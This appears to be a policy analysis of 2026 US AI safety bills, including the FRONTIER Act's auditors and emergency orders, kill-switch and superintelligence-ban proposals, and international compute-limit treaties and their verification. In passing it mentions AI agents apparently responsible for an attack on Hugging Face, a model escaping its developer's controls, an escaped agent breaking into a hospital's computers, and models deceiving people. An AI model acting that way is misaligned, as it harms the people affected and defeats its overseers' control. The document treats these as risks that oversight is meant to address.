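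Many of the people qualified to audit frontier models work for developers or used to, so strict independence rules can exclude the best auditors. A 12-month wait after leaving a developer is a tolerable compromise, although knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia or subcontract specialised work, so that no firm needs experts in everything. They also propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities, and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

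Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards don't have to meet the law's separate rules on independence and expertise. Those standards require an accountant to be competent for the task, but accounting boards have little experience deciding who is competent to audit a frontier model.

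## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the US Commerce Secretary stop a developer from training or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would also license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge whether the biggest developers' precautions are good enough. No state law yet requires anyone to make that judgement.

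### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House text sorts developers into tiers by what they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys it. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.
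- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must register, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does so. It also sends the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an IVO.

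Most of these rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The definition of an incident resembles SB 53's, but it includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out a loophole in the tiers. A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the lowest tier, so a research company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay there. If it also didn't release its models, it would not have to publish reports about them, and its only regular duty would be to report incidents. King would move a developer up if it passed either test.

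He also objects that the department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This restriction is strange because developers have already built leading models with less training compute than their predecessors. King suggests that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on designated benchmarks.

### Licences for the evaluators

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which goes further than SB 53. The bill doesn't make clear, though, whether the official could set limits on risk or only require developers to cover certain subjects. The second would define which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to require a new report or a published justification. The third would govern the licensing of IVOs.

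An organisation seeking a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe corrections and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could approve the organisation only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate. Since there is no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe, an honest official might be unable to find any applicant's plan adequate.

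The timetable makes this more serious. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with room for clients is licensed, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first such licence followed at the end of 2027, developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO.

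Once hired, an IVO would see unredacted records and interview staff. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to comment on that response. If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have to say so within a week.

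But the July text doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer could offer a weak plan, receive a highly critical opinion and keep the model on sale. It would have to publish a redacted version of the assessment, and the bad publicity might hurt it. The government could stop the model only by declaring an emergency.

King expects competition to keep IVOs' standards high, because developers will avoid any that are slow or incompetent. But each developer chooses its own IVO, so developers may also avoid strict ones. To counter this, the bill provides for revoking an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The threat of losing its licence should make an IVO more careful, but possibly not until after a disaster.

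Victims would have little recourse against a careless IVO. The bill gives IVOs immunity from suits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, few firms would verify models, because one mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars. With it, an IVO's main incentive to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

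An IVO must decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Regulators make a similar comparison for medicines, but they can use drug trials that measure benefits and side effects in the same patients. No such trial exists for comparing the time a model saves office workers with the risk that it helps someone start a pandemic.

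Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $2 billion of benefits, and the main danger is that terrorists use it to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $13 million, roughly what the US Department of Transportation uses, the pandemic would cost $13 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of the pandemic is below about 1 in 6,500. One expert might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and fail the model, while another puts it at 1 in 100,000 and passes it easily, and no existing test could show which estimate is right.

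Benefits are easier to estimate but harder to define. A developer's sales forecast is a poor guide, because customers may gain more than they pay and some of the sales may come from a rival. The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the model with. A model might bring $50 billion of benefits, only $1 billion more than its predecessor, and add $5 billion of expected catastrophic harm. It would pass if the IVO counted all its benefits, but fail if the IVO counted only the improvement. Applicants for a licence have to explain how they would assess a developer's precautions, but the bill doesn't mention how they would measure benefits.

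The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. They might include shareholders' profits and gains to users abroad. Only catastrophic risk counts against a model, so a million small frauds would carry no weight. The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk, and the bill doesn't require those who benefit to compensate those at risk.

The standard allows more risk from a more valuable model. If the model in the pandemic example brought $50 billion of benefits instead of $2 billion, the acceptable chance of a million deaths would rise to about 1 in 260. Once the benefits exceed the risk, the standard requires nothing more. A developer could refuse to buy a $10 million safeguard that would halve the risk, which SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably not have allowed.

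Still, a standard that ignored benefits might let a tiny risk block a model that could help cure diseases, and any fixed limit on risk would have required Congress to pick a number. An IVO would probably write its own limits into its plan, and the Under Secretary would decide how much risk the public should bear by approving or rejecting them. This may be a reasonable place to put the decision, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the plans.

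### An emergency order from start to finish

If an IVO concludes that a model fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a developer in any tier. For an IVO that reached its conclusion on 1 March, the slowest path would look like this:

1. By 4 March the IVO refers the matter.
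2. On 5 March the Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect immediately.
3. By 15 March the developer can apply for a hearing, which the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary conducts. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
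4. By 14 April the Secretary decides the case.
5. On 19 April, after 45 days, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which needs a written finding with reasons.
6. On 18 July, after another 90 days, the final order lapses too, unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and suing doesn't suspend the order. Until there is a final order, judges can hear only constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore keep a model switched off for about six weeks before any judge considered the evidence, whereas Fable 5's suspension in June lasted less than three weeks.

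The procedure would also have improved on that suspension by requiring the order to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and by giving Congress a copy within three days. The public might have waited longer, since the Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

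Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term may be the better deterrent, because a developer could easily earn more than $10 million a day from a model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. An order would be much less effective at restricting a model whose weights have been published, because it binds people who have downloaded them only if they knowingly act together with the developer.

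### How soon is "imminent"?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe is not imminent. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so on this reading the Secretary could stop almost any model that might help make a pathogen, even if an IVO had found that its benefits outweighed the danger.

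A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and expect evidence that a disaster was close. The power would then come too late for many models. Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a new model can escape its developer's controls, and nobody knows whether it ever would. That risk would justify holding the model back for more tests, but a court could hardly call a disaster imminent. By the time the evidence was strong enough, the model might have escaped.

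The bill covers models that only the developer's staff use, but the Secretary first has to learn that they exist. A developer could start using a model internally the day after sending its quarterly summary and not have to send another for three months. An IVO might notice sooner, but only very large developers need one. A large developer's framework must cover how it assesses each model for catastrophic capabilities and uses the results to decide whether to use the model internally, but the bill doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve that decision.

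The Hugging Face attack shows how little an emergency order can do about a fast-moving incident. The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source, so an order could have halted further tests but not the attack itself. Suhas Subramanyam, the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsor, has called for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such language might do more to prevent a repeat.

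### What the rival proposals would change

Trahan's summary of 19 November deals with several of these weaknesses. The government would assign evaluators, so developers could not choose a lenient one. Developers would have to report near misses. Corrective orders would fill the gap between an IVO's advice and an emergency halt, provided officials could use them before a danger became imminent. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models.

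Other members of Congress want the government to examine models itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary, and a discussion draft followed. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of the main bills, partly because developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

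Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system in which IVOs do the assessments. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's view that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about clearances, which matter for testing models' knowledge of weapons. It is less clear whether the NSA has enough people to review every frontier model within 60 days.

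The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outsiders. The bill also covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt during its first months on sale, when its dangers are least known.

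Anthropic's October draft bill would require a judge to order any halt. This is the best protection against an official who wants to punish a company, and it would have made the June suspension much harder. But a judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly, without the specialist staff a regulator might have. One compromise would let an official stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline, which included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

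| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what finding | What reviews or limits the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government testing and safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None, because the developer needs approval before release | Assessment by IVOs |
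| American AI Security Act | NSA, by making recommendations the developer must follow | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threat | The developer may release the model if the review misses its deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A judge | The case for a halt, proved in court | The judge decides before the halt begins |

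OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 relies more on severe-risk evaluations, comparable public reports, outside audits and conditions on what the government buys. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these requirements depend on evaluation methods and other tools that don't yet exist and would have to be developed first. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's IVOs and, to some extent, to every proposal in the table. A law could fund that work first. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the government's own testing centre, whatever happens to the rest of the bill.

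Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports. Supporters' best argument is that the bill doesn't write today's tests into law, so evaluators can change their methods without waiting for Congress, though this flexibility is useful only if someone eventually develops the methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The most serious criticism is that the bill leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to private evaluators and gives them a standard they have no way to apply consistently.

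### Prospects after the elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

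Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but will normally need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. But his Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so he may object less to audits than to a law requiring them.

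Republican support is therefore essential, and it isn't clear which bill can attract it. In early December, the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, but the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision did not. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill in September. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so the industry lacks its main reason to want a federal law.

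Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting a testing and audit bill of his own. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters worried about electricity bills do not necessarily support federal licences for evaluators, and a law on data centres might satisfy many of them.

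## Bans, pauses and international limits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States, however careful its developer was. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill has not left committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

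### What the Act forbids

The Act defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

The first definition changed during September. Sanders and Casar's original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The later press release, which Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds". On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence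 (roughly, AI that equals human reasoning). If he was right, the original wording might have banned the model.

Neither summary specifies whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field. A model that beats most people, but not the best experts, at law, chemistry and programming would be illegal on one reading and legal on the other. The second definition is hard to test because nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system could disempower humanity. A developer would have to judge this before building the system, since building it would be a crime.

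Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. But *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the last of these as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because existing models can already deceive people, so a ban on that capacity could remove them from the market, while a watch list would not.

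### When the pause would end

The Act would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold the EU uses. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A strict, permanent licensing system would then replace the pause. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

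The length of the pause would therefore depend largely on the president, who would choose the department's leaders. A president who disliked the law could hire people quickly, approve weak rules and end the pause within months. The pause could last for years if appointments were slow or the Senate refused to confirm nominees. A court might also have to decide whether a department with a few empty posts is "fully staffed".

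### Three cases of AI building AI

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a separate bill against the practice. Either law would have to distinguish banned self-improvement from the help developers already get from AI.

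A coding agent might make a company's training software 20% faster, with engineers requesting the change, checking it and still deciding what to train. The agent would have helped to build a better model, but it wouldn't have modified its own functions or replaced the people who develop AI. A ban broad enough to cover this work would forbid a lot of ordinary programming.

Suppose an agent runs 200 training experiments, picks the best five and proposes a recipe for the next model, which a manager approves after ten minutes of review. The agent did nearly all the research, even though a human formally made the decision. The law would need a test of how much human involvement is enough. A test that only counted approvals would encourage companies to have people sign off without careful review.

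The third case is a system that chooses the design, data and training method for its successor and then starts the training run. This is clearly what Casar meant by AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". But it may not count as a system that modifies its own functions, because the successor is a separate model and the original doesn't change. An assistant that rewrites its own stored instructions seems to fit that wording better, even though it may be harmless.

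A disclosure rule would be easier to write. The disclosure and audit duties that Trahan wants for AI-assisted development could cover all three cases, and lawmakers would not have to decide which to forbid.

### Why other countries matter

An American pause would bind only developers within reach of American law. If those developers were eight months ahead of their foreign rivals, a one-year pause would leave them four months behind, assuming the rivals kept advancing at the same speed. The rivals might slow down, since some of them learn from American models, but they could still build a superintelligence, which would threaten Americans too.

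This is why some people in the industry oppose a compulsory national pause without an international agreement, as Casar acknowledged. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The Act would direct the new department to pursue international agreements with the State Department, but the American pause could start before any were reached.

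### Treaties modelled on nuclear ones

The usual models for international limits on AI are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Under the treaty, most countries agreed not to have nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

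*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and help share AI's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that met the agency's standards import the most advanced chips. The paper also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project.

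The comparison with nuclear controls works well for the supply chain. Belfield reports that each product on the international nuclear control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

The comparison with uranium works less well for what happens afterwards. Physics fixes roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with uranium. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but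 the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and forecast the weather the next.

The bargain would also differ from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons and mostly restrained everyone else. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would first have to restrain the leading powers, the United States and China. The better China becomes at making advanced chips, the less it would gain from access to American-designed ones as a reward for joining.

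### Limits a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would each ban training any model above a set compute limit: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Total operations banned above | Operations per second banned above | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
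|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | No limit set | 10^22 operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No limit set | No level set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 operations |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 operations |

The proposed limits on training compute range from about a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4 to twice what xAI used for Grok 4. The strictest would forbid anyone to repeat GPT-4's training run, which took place before 2023.

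Limits on computing speed can matter more than limits on total training computation. Aguirre's plan and Miotti and colleagues' plan both ban training above 10^27 operations, but the latter is much stricter because its speed limit is lower. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 19 months at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 operations a second, compared with 58 days at Aguirre's limit of 10^20.

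The other four proposals set no limit because they concentrate on how to verify an agreement. This leaves negotiators with little guidance on which limit to choose, although the omission isn't a disagreement about the number.

### What inspectors could establish

A register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because few plants make them, but many chips already in use would be hard to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A register also can't show what a chip is computing.

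Inspectors at a declared data centre could install tamper-proof cameras, compare power and network use with the work the company declared, and rerun part of a training run to see whether the results match. A match would show that the company had described that run honestly, but it would not rule out other training elsewhere. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the data centre's power shut off.

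Chips could be built to report their activity, or to run only with a current licence, which would reduce the number of inspectors needed to check compliance. But older chips lack the necessary security features, and it is unclear whether outside sensors could always make up for this.

Satellite images, sales records, electricity data and inspectors are available today. Chip-level reporting and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained still need work before a treaty could rely on them.

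The hardest task is finding hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels have. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

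The strictest limits on training compute are the hardest to check. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could then break a limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. Breaking a limit of 10^27 within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a limit they can verify and one low enough to prevent dangerous models. Better algorithms will make that choice harder every year.

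The figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that deliberately concealed a site might hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave aside how the United States and China would check each other and what would happen to a country caught cheating, which may be harder to settle than the technical questions.

### The case against a pause

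A pause would delay any benefits from the next models. Casar himself expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs from AI. Suppose a one-year delay to new treatments caused 500,000 deaths. Counting only lives, the pause would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 1 in 16,000. Supporters think it would reduce that chance by far more, while opponents can fairly reply that nobody has measured either the deaths from delay or the reduction in risk. The loss would be limited to what newer models would add, since the Act would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots.

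Another objection is that a pause rewards cheats, who keep working while honest developers stop. They might need a long time to benefit, though. At the same 40% utilization, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, only a quarter of the total used to train Grok 4. This delay is a good reason to discount the objection for a short pause, but a poor one for a permanent ban, because cheats would have better methods and more chips each year.

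The objection about power is the most convincing. *Bern notice*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that one federal agency would decide which advanced systems may proceed, and that politics could influence its decisions. The suspension of Fable 5 gives some support to that worry. Sanders answers that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" already hold this power and write their own rules. That is a good reason for public oversight, but it doesn't show that a new department would use its powers fairly. Published standards and quick access to a court would help.

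### The calls to slow down

AI company employees also called for a slowdown in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and several endorsed the Sanders bill in September. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

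Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Neither company promised to stop if its rivals continued, so the two harder steps still depended on other companies and governments.

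President Trump was moving in the other direction, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", though he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. That week he received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. On 25 September the United States announced a channel between the two countries for discussing AI incidents, and a dialogue that it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

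The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could quickly explain that the agent had escaped and that the break-in was not a state attack. But the channel wouldn't limit what either country builds. Khanna wants the two governments to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a much smaller step than a ban, but each country would have to let inspectors from the other, or from an international agency, into its data centres.
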